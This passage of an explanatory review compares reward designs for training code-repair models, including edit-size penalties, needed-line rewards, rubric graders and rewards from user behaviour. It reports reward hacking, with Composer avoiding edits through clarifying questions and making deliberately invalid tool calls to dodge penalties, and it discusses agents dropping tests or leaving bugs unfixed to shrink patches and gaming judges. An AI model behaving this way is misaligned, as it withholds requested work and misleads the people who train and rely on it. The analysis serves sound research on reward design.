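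### Subtracting the excess from the reward

Zhu and colleagues used both tests and size. In their training, a repair that passes the tests earns

r = 0.1 − e

where e is the excess edit distance, or how much more the repair changes than the known one. A repair that fails the tests, or that Python can't read, earns −0.2. The trainer then subtracts the average reward of all attempts at the same task. With four attempts, the results might look like this:

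| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, excess 0 | 0.10 | +0.16 |
| Passes, excess 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.11 |
| Passes, excess 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Fails | −0.20 | −0.14 |

Training discourages the third attempt as strongly as the failed one. A passing repair with an excess of 0.40 would earn −0.30, less than a failed repair. In a 100-token function with one wrong token, a model reaches this point by correcting the token and adding 44 more, or about four lines of code. GPT-5.4 with more reasoning averaged an excess of 0.395 on the damaged functions, so many of its working repairs would have earned less than a failure.

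Ranking a large fix that works below a failed attempt is defensible when every bug has a known small repair. It is riskier for real bugs, which may have several good fixes of different sizes. Even for the damaged functions, some of the repairs that were much larger than needed were reasonable alternatives. If a model's only passing attempts were large, this reward would train it to favor its failed attempts.

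The size of the known repair is the same for every attempt at a task, so it doesn't affect which passing attempt ranks highest. It only determines how large a passing repair can be before it ranks below a failure.

### Training a small model to edit less

Zhu and colleagues compared this reward with three ways of learning from examples. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten artificial bugs each:

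- SFT used the known repairs as targets.
- Rejection-sampled SFT used the model's own repairs. The model wrote eight for each program, and the researchers kept the three smallest that passed.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) taught the model to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning used the reward above, with 16 attempts per program.

They then tested the models on familiar kinds of bugs and on 20 kinds that were not in the training data, such as swapping "min" and "max". They also used LiveCodeBench, a test of writing programs from scratch, on which the untrained model scored 32.6%.

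| Method | Familiar bugs repaired | Unfamiliar bugs repaired | Excess on unfamiliar bugs | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled SFT | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

SFT seems to have taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage. Fewer than half of the SFT model's repairs of unfamiliar bugs passed, and its small amount of excess editing was measured only on those that did. Reinforcement learning repaired about as many unfamiliar bugs as DPO with roughly half the excess, and it was the only method that didn't lower the LiveCodeBench score.

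Making more attempts doesn't fully explain the advantage. With eight attempts per program, the model trained with reinforcement learning still repaired 76.3% of the unfamiliar bugs, and its excess was 0.030. The researchers also got nearly the full effect by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original model unchanged. They conclude that minimal editing is largely a preference the model can learn rather than a new coding skill.

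Training also reduced excess editing on real bugs in another language. Zhu and colleagues tested the models on bugs confined to one method in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from Java projects. The 4B model's average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14B model, the excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074 and the pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. These models solve so few of the Java bugs that the edit sizes come only from the easiest ones.

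#### Different versions of the reward

The researchers also changed what the reward measured. These results are again for unfamiliar bugs:

| Reward | Repaired | Excess | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit size and cognitive complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

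Penalizing cognitive complexity as well made the repairs more complex, perhaps because the score is too coarse for such small fixes. The model penalized only for edit size repaired more than three-quarters of the bugs, even though under the stated formula it could have gotten the best score by returning the damaged program unchanged. This may be because failed repairs still received the fixed penalty. Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to their data, in which the correct repair is always small.

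#### Whether the correctness reward made edits larger

The model trained for correctness alone had almost four times the excess of the model trained with both reward terms. The untrained model might have made equally large edits, so this doesn't show that the correctness reward enlarged them.

The only figures for the untrained model come from a separate test with one bug per program, where it repaired 74.5% of the bugs with an excess of 0.089. The excess after correctness training was 0.189, but this was measured in the main test, which used one or two bugs per program. Two other models had lower excess in the one-bug test than in the main test: 0.024 instead of 0.050 for reinforcement learning with both terms, and 0.061 instead of 0.107 for rejection-sampled SFT. The difference between the tests could therefore explain most of the gap between 0.089 and 0.189.

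The one-bug experiment is a fair test of the size penalty. Reinforcement learning cut the excess from 0.089 to 0.024, while the share of bugs repaired rose slightly, from 74.5% to 75.3%.

Newer experiments in *PreciseCoder* also give mixed evidence on whether correctness rewards make edits larger. While a 4B model trained on a tests-only reward, its average edit to the training programs grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines. But on programs held back for testing, its average edit shrank from 15.3 lines before training to 13.8 after. A 9B model's edits also shrank, from 13.7 lines to 11.9, while a 27B model's grew from 7.4 to 7.9. Tests-only training made the edits of all three models less precise, since a smaller share of the edited lines was needed for the repair.

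### A penalty for bugs the model can already fix

The method by Ke and colleagues, called PRepair, doesn't need a known repair for its reward. It compares passing attempts with one another, and it applies the penalty only when most attempts at a bug pass. In their preferred setting, the threshold is 80%. Below it, every passing repair earns 1. Above it, a passing repair earns

R = 1 − β × σ((D − m) / s)

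D is the number of changed lines divided by the length of the program, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of D among the passing attempts. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β at 0.05, a passing repair gets a reward of at least 0.95, and a failing one gets 0.

Such a small penalty can have a large effect because of how GRPO, the training method, adjusts rewards. Suppose the model makes ten attempts, and half of the passing ones change 2 lines while the other half change 10. The table shows each attempt's reward and advantage:

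| Attempt | If eight of ten pass | If all ten pass |
|---|---|---|
| Passes, changes 2 lines | 0.987, advantage +0.53 | 0.987, advantage +1.00 |
| Passes, changes 10 lines | 0.963, advantage +0.47 | 0.963, advantage −1.00 |
| Fails | 0, advantage −2.00 | none |

As long as some attempts fail the tests, the model mostly learns to pass them. Once all attempts pass, their rewards differ only by the penalty for edit size. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is now tiny, so the small penalty becomes the whole training signal.

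This may explain why the threshold mattered little. With the penalty switched on for every bug, the 7B model passed 90.7% of its Python repairs, compared with 91.2% at the 80% threshold. A stronger penalty reduced the pass rate more. Raising β to 0.25 lowered it to 88.8%, and a β of 0.2 with a 50% threshold lowered it to 85.1%, slightly below the untrained model.

For training, Ke and colleagues had each model put bugs into correct programs, and then kept the four most varied of 32 damaged versions. In the results below, the first number is the pass rate and the second is the share of passing repairs that were no larger than the known repair:

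| Model and language | Untrained | Correctness only | With the size penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 53.8%, 63% | 80.5%, 43% | 79.1%, 86% |
| 7B, Python | 86.3%, 70% | 89.8%, 53% | 91.2%, 90% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9%, 74% | 47.9%, 39% | 52.6%, 71% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4%, 64% | 68.4%, 12% | 68.7%, 99% |

The penalty reversed the growth in edits almost everywhere. The exception was the 3B model in Verilog, where the share of small repairs only returned to about its original level. This model passed only about half the time, so perhaps few bugs reached the threshold for the penalty.

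A smaller edit can also be more accurate. In one example, a Python function was supposed to round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. It handled the input carefully but rounded halves the wrong way. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function and introduced new errors, while the model trained with the penalty only swapped the two rounding operations.

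Small edits are also faster to generate because more of the answer matches the original code. A program can copy the next few tokens from that code as a guess, and the model can check them all at once. Ke and colleagues found that training with the penalty made generation up to 15% faster, while training only for correctness made it up to 35% slower.

### Learning from examples of small repairs

Two related methods use examples to teach models to make small edits. AdaPatcher (Dai et al., 2025) first trains a model to locate the bug from a record of the program running, then uses a variant of DPO to make the model prefer repairs that keep more of the original code. PAFT (Yang et al., 2026) fine-tunes a model on repairs that preserve the existing code.

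Zhu and colleagues tested AdaPatcher's preference training on their own data, but omitted the bug-locating step because they had no records of the programs running. The resulting model repaired 71.8% of the unfamiliar bugs with an excess of 0.064, while the model trained with reinforcement learning repaired 78.2% with an excess of 0.050. When they applied preference training to only a small set of added weights, the model repaired 78.3%, but the excess rose to 0.082. This is only a partial test of AdaPatcher, since knowing where the bug is should help a model avoid changing other code.

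### From single functions to repositories

Luo and colleagues tried AdaPatcher and PRepair on SWE-bench Verified. They gave each method the issue and the code that an existing system had selected, and used its patch in place of that system's own. The table shows how many of the 500 tasks each version solved:

| System | Original patches | AdaPatcher | PRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 254 | 204 | 205 |
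| SWE-agent | 333 | 271 | 255 |
| Moatless | 354 | 265 | 252 |
| OpenHands | 359 | 276 | 264 |

The replacements solved 19% to 29% fewer tasks, and their patches were on average 17% to 462% larger than the developers' patches, depending on the system. Luo and colleagues conclude that methods designed for single functions don't transfer to repositories.

The preference for small edits may not have caused the losses. Both methods train small models, while most of the original patches came from much stronger ones. The small models also had to write new patches without seeing the original ones or exploring the repository. A fair test would compare the same small model trained with and without the size penalty.

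*PreciseCoder* trained Qwen3.5-9B on single-file bugs, with and without a penalty on large edits, and then ran it in the SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Verified. The untrained model solved 25.9% of the tasks. When training rewarded only passing tests, the model solved 28.1%, and its successful patches were on average 58% larger than the developers'. With the penalty from PRepair, it solved 27.1%, and its successful patches were 37% larger. The two trained models differ by only about five of the 500 tasks, so the penalty seems to have made patches smaller with little loss in solved tasks.

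The same tests also suggest that outcome rewards don't always enlarge patches. Tests-only training reduced the 27B model's average excess in successful repository patches from 62% to 47%.

None of these studies trained an agent on whole repositories with a size penalty. *SWE-RL* used real issues, but its model was given the files and wrote a single answer. *PreciseCoder* trained an agent that could view and edit code over five turns, but each task had only one file, and the reward measured whether the edited lines were needed rather than how large the edit was. Ke and colleagues expect their approach to suit larger projects, where agents submit patches, but they leave testing this to future work.

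A size penalty could help in repositories in ways that tests on single functions can't show. A reproduction script left in the patch adds lines, so an agent would have a reason to delete it. But an agent working in a repository also has more ways to harm the project by making its patch smaller.

### Small patches that leave work undone

An agent can shrink its patch by leaving out anything the tests don't check. Suppose ten attempts contain the same two-line fix, and five of them also add an eight-line regression test. If all ten pass, the rewards are the same as in the PRepair example above, so the attempts without a regression test get an advantage of +1 and those with one get −1. Training would teach the agent to stop writing tests, even though agents' tests often catch bugs that the benchmark's own tests miss.

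Developers could leave test files out of the count. That would protect useful tests, but an agent could then leave a scratch script in the patch without penalty if the script was named like a test.

A penalty can also encourage duplicated code. Say a new page needs a ten-line check that another page already contains. Copying it adds ten lines. Moving it into a shared function removes ten lines from the old page, adds eleven for the function, and adds a one-line call to each page, for 23 changed lines in total. Most maintainers would prefer the shared function because they can later correct it in one place. If the shared function already exists, though, calling it is the smallest change, so the penalty encourages reuse.

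The same conflict arises when a bug exists in several places. If three pages each have their own copy of a faulty date check, but the issue mentions only one page and the tests cover only that page, the penalty favors fixing one copy and leaving two broken. In the CronTab case, an agent's narrow fix passed the tests for its task but later caused the agent to fail most of the tests for another task.

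A small patch can still have a large effect. Suppose someone asks for an import page to accept empty dates. Changing the shared parse_date function might take one line but affect every page that uses it, while changing the import page might take three lines and affect nothing else. The right choice depends on whether the other pages should accept empty dates too. If neither the request nor the code makes this clear, a careful developer would ask, but a reward based on tests and patch size would count a run that stops to ask as a failure.

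These studies didn't measure duplicated code, missing tests or incomplete fixes, which have little chance to arise in short functions with one known local repair. Better tests would catch some of these problems, and a light penalty would leave more room for useful additions. The LiveCodeBench results suggest that a size penalty need not damage general coding ability, but writing new programs doesn't test how well a model maintains existing ones.

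#### Work without a reference patch

A new feature or an open-ended request has no known smallest patch, so the reward in *SWE-RL* can't be used, and Zhu and colleagues' formula has no clear point at which an edit becomes too large. PRepair avoids this problem by comparing attempts to one another, but it still needs tests to decide which pass. In feature work, two passing attempts may also differ in size because one does more of what the user wanted, and the penalty would then favor the less complete one.

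### Rewarding needed lines

An edit of any length can be necessary or superfluous. In *PreciseCoder*, the correlation between smaller edits and passing the tests was only 0.13 for the untrained 4B model and 0.14 for the 9B model. The researchers therefore rewarded models for the share of edited lines that were necessary for the repair.

They measure precision, the share of edited lines that the repair needs, in much the same way as *Precise Debugging Benchmark*. Two-thirds of the reward comes from passing all the tests. The other third combines precision with recall, the share of bugs fixed. A passing repair that needs only one of its ten edited lines has 10% precision and 100% recall, so it scores 2 × 0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.18 on this combined measure. A passing repair with no unneeded lines scores 1.

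The trainer adjusts the two parts of the reward separately and weights them so that every passing attempt scores higher than every failing one. An attempt that fixes one of two bugs can also get partial credit, whereas PRepair gives it none.

The table shows the pass rate and average number of edited lines on single-line bugs:

| Model | Tests only | Tests and size penalty | Tests and needed lines |
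|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 55.1%, 13.8 lines | 53.3%, 3.7 lines | 55.3%, 3.0 lines |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.9%, 11.9 lines | 59.3%, 3.5 lines | 62.5%, 3.0 lines |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 76.3%, 7.9 lines | 77.3%, 2.7 lines | 79.3%, 2.6 lines |

The researchers argue that penalizing large edits leads to fewer correct repairs. The 9B result fits this, since the penalty lowered the pass rate by 4.6 points, but the 4B model's pass rate fell only a little and the 27B model did slightly better with the penalty. Of the three rewards, the reward for needed lines had the highest pass rate at two model sizes and the smallest edits at all three sizes.

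On SWE-bench Verified, the 9B model trained this way solved 32.7% of the tasks, and its successful patches were 29% larger than the developers'. Both figures are better than those from training with the size penalty. Training used only single-file bugs, so the results suggest that precise editing can transfer to repositories.

Both rewards also made models less likely to change working code. The models received 1,512 correct programs with a prompt saying they contained errors. The 27B model left 31.1% unchanged before training and 26.9% after tests-only training. It left 44.4% unchanged after training with the size penalty and 45.8% after training with the reward for needed lines. But the model trained with the size penalty broke 16.6% of the correct programs, slightly more than before training (15.5%), while the one trained with the reward for needed lines broke 11.1%.

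Rewarding needed lines still requires a reference repair for every training task, although the researchers suggest that a model could write one where no human fix exists. The method also uses tests to determine which lines are needed, so a regression test, a useful comment or a fix for an untested page would count as unneeded even if a maintainer wanted it.

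## Rewards that imitate a reviewer

Unlike the task tests, a reviewer can value a regression test or a useful comment, and can object to a small patch that leaves work undone. Developers have tried to put this kind of judgment into the reward in three ways:

- A model grades each patch against written criteria, called a rubric.
- A model trained on past reviews predicts whether reviewers will accept a patch, or how much of it they will keep.
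- The developer releases the model to real users and rewards it when they keep its edits.

### Tests first, then a ranking

Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe a rubric method called GAGAR, which Xiaomi used to train its MiMo-V2.6 models. It has six steps:

1. The model attempts a task 16 times, and tests sort the attempts into passes and failures. The trainer drops the task if all attempts pass or all fail.
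2. A grader, which is itself an AI agent, gets the repository, every patch, the test results and the full record of each attempt. It can run checks of its own, and it must support each criticism with evidence from a patch, a run or a test.
3. The grader scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria: the approach (30% of the total), precision (25%), minimality (20%), side effects (15%) and consistency with the project's code (10%). Unrelated refactoring and redundant helper functions lower the minimality score.
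4. The scores place each patch in one of three tiers. The top tier requires at least 4 on every criterion. A patch falls to the bottom tier if it contains a confirmed unrequested rewrite, or if it scores 2 or less on both minimality and side effects. A few other serious faults have the same result.
5. The trainer multiplies each passing patch's advantage by a factor between 0.2 and 1, depending on its tier and its rank within the tier.
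6. The trainer then scales up the advantages of all passing patches so that their total is the same as before.

The last step keeps the failed attempts from outweighing the successful ones. In a run without it, the average attempt grew from 47,100 to 114,100 tokens over 30 training steps, compared with 46,500 to 69,900 with it.

#### A tidy patch, a bulky patch and a failing patch

Suppose a model makes three attempts at the parse_date bug. The first contains the fix and a regression test. The second contains the same fix with a type check, a log line and a renamed variable. The third fails the tests. The grader might give the two passing patches these scores:

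| Patch | Approach | Precision | Minimality | Side effects | Consistency | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.90 |
| Bulky | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.40 |

The tidy patch is in the top tier and gets a factor of 1. The bulky one is alone in the middle tier, so its factor is 0.85. The two factors add up to 1.85 instead of 2, so the trainer multiplies both advantages by 2/1.85, or about 1.08. The bulky patch's factor would have been 0.2 if the grader had found an unrequested rewrite in it.

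| Attempt | Advantage from tests alone | Bulky patch in the middle tier | Bulky patch in the bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | +0.33 | +0.36 | +0.52 |
| Bulky | +0.33 | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Failing | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.64 |

The failing attempt's advantage changes slightly in the last column because GAGAR limits the scaling to a factor of 1.5 and then adjusts all three advantages so they average zero.

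The bulky patch keeps a positive advantage in both cases, so training still reinforces it, but less than the tidy one. This avoids a risk of Zhu and colleagues' size penalty, which can rank a large working fix below a failure. But it also penalizes ordinary surplus edits only lightly. With several patches in the middle tier, the lowest-ranked one would get a factor of 0.4, a stronger penalty.

If all the passing patches have the same surplus edits, they may tie, and the advantages are then the same as with tests alone. GAGAR also provides no training signal for tidiness on tasks that the model always solves, because the trainer drops them. PRepair's size penalty has its strongest effect on those tasks.

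#### Results of the training

Dong and colleagues trained the smaller MiMo model, Flash, on coding tasks with and without GAGAR. The tests-only run fell from 58.5% to 50.2% on the DeepSWE benchmark between steps 20 and 28, and the researchers stopped it there. At step 28, the GAGAR run scored 62.2% and took fewer turns per task (111.6 compared with 132.3).

Claude Opus 5 judged the quality of patches from attempts at 30 DeepSWE tasks without knowing which model had made them. The average score on the five criteria was 4.03 with GAGAR and 3.70 without it. Among passing patches, those from the GAGAR model had an average win rate of 69.8%. The clearest improvements were in precision, minimality and side effects.

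This is good evidence that the training taught the model what the rubric rewards, but weaker evidence that a maintainer would find the patches tidier. The judge used the same criteria as the training, and Opus 5 had graded for an early version of the system. The average scores also include failed attempts, which were probably more common in the tests-only run, but the win rate avoids this problem. Dong and colleagues don't report how many lines the patches changed or how many leftover files they contained.

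### Other models trained on judgments of quality

Cursor's reward for Composer 2 covers "correctness, succinctness, and conformance to software engineering principles", according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. During training, the model still began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, which tests alone would not have caught.

Cursor also chose not to divide advantages by the standard deviation, the step that made PRepair's tiny size penalty effective. When the differences between attempts come from a model's grades, this division could magnify the grader's mistakes too.

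Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) describes a similar mix of rewards for its model Lumen Outpost. During training, Cosine first checks that an edit is correct, then deducts points for needless complexity, duplicated logic, dead code and departures from the project's conventions. It also rewards minimal patches and the reuse of existing code. The deduction for duplication counteracts the copying that a penalty on size alone can encourage.

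Lumen Outpost scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Cosine's own Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it builds on. Cosine describes this as an improvement of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The announcement doesn't report patch size separately. It also doesn't compare the model with a version trained only on tests, so the improvement may not all come from the quality rewards.

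#### A rubric that rewards writing scripts

A rubric can also encourage clutter. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to choose examples for fine-tuning a ByteDance model. In one version, the agent proposed several actions at each step, and a grader picked the best. Only runs that passed the tests went into the training set of 500.

The resulting model solved up to 42.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.6% when the researchers selected runs by tests alone. But a quarter of the rubric's score depended on following an ideal workflow, in which the agent writes a reproduction script, fixes the bug, writes a more comprehensive test script and finishes with a summary. This workflow doesn't include deleting the scripts. In the version with the best results, 9.8% of runs created a reproduction script, compared with 6.6% for tests alone.

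Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many of these scripts remained in the final patches. A rubric that judges the agent's steps but not its leftover files can therefore improve the process without making the patch tidier.

#### A developer's report of fewer unneeded files

Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that Cognition's coding model SWE-1.6 avoids the unnecessary unit tests and documentation that SWE-1.5 wrote. This is the most direct claim by any of these developers that training reduced surplus files. But they give no numbers and don't describe the reward responsible, so the change can't be credited to a rubric.

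The same post reports new problems, including overthinking and a model checking its own work excessively, which Baronio and colleagues blame on large-scale reinforcement learning. These problems don't affect the size of the patch, but the user has to wait longer and may have to approve more commands.

### Learning from past reviews

A model can learn to imitate reviewers from the millions of pull requests that projects have merged or rejected, but a rejection often has little to do with the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 717 agent-made pull requests by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). They found that 35.7% of the rejections clearly resulted from a failure by the agent, 31.2% came from constraints in the project's workflow, and 33.1% had no visible reason.

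Whether a pull request is merged also depends on who submits it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 659,501 pull requests from 2014, before coding agents existed. Earlier contact with the project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. A model trained on such decisions could learn to recognize trusted contributors instead of good patches.

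A reward model trained to imitate reviewers could also learn to judge a pull request by its description. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) examined agents' security-related pull requests and found that the best predictors of rejection were title length, pull request size and description length. An agent rewarded by a model that had learned this pattern might raise its score by rewriting the description without removing the unrequested edits.

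One alternative is code survival, which *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) calculates as the share of an agent's code that remains in the final merged version. This is much closer to a measure of unwanted changes than whether the code was merged. If a reviewer has an agent remove 40 of its 100 lines before merging the rest, the survival score is 0.6, even though the merge counts as a complete success.

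Survival was also easier to predict than merging, with the model trained on survival reaching an AUC of 0.69 and the one trained on merges 0.58. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Neither score is high, and they aren't directly comparable because the models predicted different outcomes. Measuring survival also fails to flag surplus code that nobody removed, and it counts against needed code that a reviewer rewrote.

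### Rewards from live users

Cursor can see what happens to an edit in its own editor, so it doesn't have to wait for a merge. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how the company trains its coding model on users' responses. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns the responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for regressions before releasing the next version. The cycle takes about five hours.

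Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The measure of agent edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. This suggests that users got slightly more of what they wanted. It doesn't show whether the edits became smaller, because a user who doesn't read the patch will keep any unnecessary check the agent added along with the fix.

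Cursor's Tab, a simpler product that suggests code as a programmer types, gives clearer evidence of restraint. Cursor trained a new version using feedback from users. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Some of that increase may come from withholding the least certain suggestions, though users wanted those withheld.

#### Avoiding blame

Composer also learned to hold back, but in a way that made it less useful. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, but not writing code could not. Jackson and colleagues found that the model had started asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid editing persisted however rarely the model edited. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor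 changed the reward.

A count of unwanted edits would probably have fallen during this period, so developers who measure tidiness also need to measure how much of the requested work gets done.

The other case involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

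Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with with real users than in a simulated test, because users notice when their work isn't getting done. This is plausible for a model that stops editing, but less convincing for surplus edits, since a user may not notice an extra fallback until months later, after the feedback has gone into training.

### How reliable the judgments are

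Model judges often agree about surplus edits, but less than the raw percentages suggest. When Goel and colleagues checked whether code blocks were required, two models agreed on 72 of 80 blocks (90%). Their kappa was 0.63, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement because most blocks got the same label, so two judges would often agree by chance.

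When two models labeled the purpose of steps in agents' runs, they agreed on 84.4% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.69. On the simpler question of whether a step was debugging, they agreed 89% of the time, but the kappa was only 0.55.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, because both might favor code that looks thorough. Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either, since METR's maintainers accepted only about 68% of patches that projects had already merged.

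#### Rubrics written for one repository

A grader given only a general rule that changes should be small has to guess what the task needs. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent first explores the repository and then writes a rubric for each issue. Some criteria cover whether edits are minimal and local, while others penalize broad refactoring, mass renaming and unneeded changes to dependencies. A second model then marks each criterion as met or not.

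The researchers used the rubrics to choose among 16 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. With one coding model, the chosen patches solved 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 39.6% for a random choice. Rubrics written without access to the repository did 1.4 percentage points worse with this model and 4.0 points worse with another. Specific criteria also made grading more consistent. When a model graded each criterion five times, its answers varied for 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by a weaker model.

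Consistent grading can still be wrong. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to examine cases where a patch passed the tests but scored poorly on the rubric. It classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual input. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. Even the human developers' patches lost points for where and how widely they edited, because some rubrics required a particular location. A model trained on such a rubric could learn to avoid a good fix.

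People can catch some of these faults before a rubric goes into use. For FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, maintainers wrote the rubrics for their own projects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how each task's author then tried to get a passing score with a bad solution, and to write a good solution that the rubric would wrongly reject. Each author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that the scores reflected the differences. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, so this process would be hard to repeat for the thousands of tasks used in training.

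#### More judges and direct comparisons

Averaging several judges' grades should reduce random errors, but it won't remove a preference they share. Judges from different developers might share fewer preferences. A more powerful judge seems to help only a little once the criteria are specific. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning level raised the share of solved tasks from 52.6% to 55.0%, a difference within the margin of error.

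Hiding the agent's account from the judge may also help. Raghavendra and colleagues gave the judge only the issue, the rubric and the patch, because earlier research had found that an agent's reasoning can sway the verdict. GAGAR's grader reads the full run, which helps it determine why an edit was made but also exposes it to the agent's justifications.

Comparing two patches may be easier than scoring each one. The annotators in Zhu and colleagues' study nearly always found the smaller of two working repairs easier to review. Huang and colleagues had their grader choose between pairs of longer stretches of a run instead of scoring single actions. The final model's score rose from 39.3% to 40.2%, but the length of what the grader judged had also changed. Choosing the better of two bulky patches also doesn't show that either is acceptable.

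A judge that picks good patches may still be a poor source of rewards. *SWE-RM* (2025) reports that two judges can select patches about equally well and still produce very different results in reinforcement learning. During training, the model changes and can find patches that a judge overrates. Raghavendra and colleagues leave training on their rubrics to future work and list this kind of gaming among the difficulties.

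### Tidiness: what developers have measured and what they propose

GAGAR provides the best evidence so far that a reviewer-style reward makes an agent's patches tidier, and that evidence is another model's grades. The published results for Composer, Lumen Outpost and the ByteDance model show better task scores, better overall quality scores or more satisfied users. None of these measures separates surplus edits from other aspects of patch quality.

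Several proposals would make the reward more specific. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) describes a rubric for each issue that lists the files and functions likely to matter and the kind of edit the fix needs. FrontierCode has automatic scope checks that can forbid changes to certain files, require the agent to delete others, or limit the number of changed lines. The benchmark also runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they must fail. A reward with that check could encourage a regression test that detects the bug without rewarding tests that pass whether or not the bug is there.

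FrontierCode uses these checks to grade finished models, and Lu and colleagues don't report training a model on them. When they introduced the benchmark in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. Cognition has since revised the benchmark twice, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists results for the new versions separately, so that score doesn't describe current models.

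Dong and colleagues could test tidiness better with patches they already have. They could take the patches that passed on the DeepSWE benchmark, with and without GAGAR, and revert one block at a time to find unneeded blocks. If the model trained with GAGAR left fewer of them on the same tasks, without omitting behavior the developers wanted, its higher minimality scores would reflect a real change in the code.
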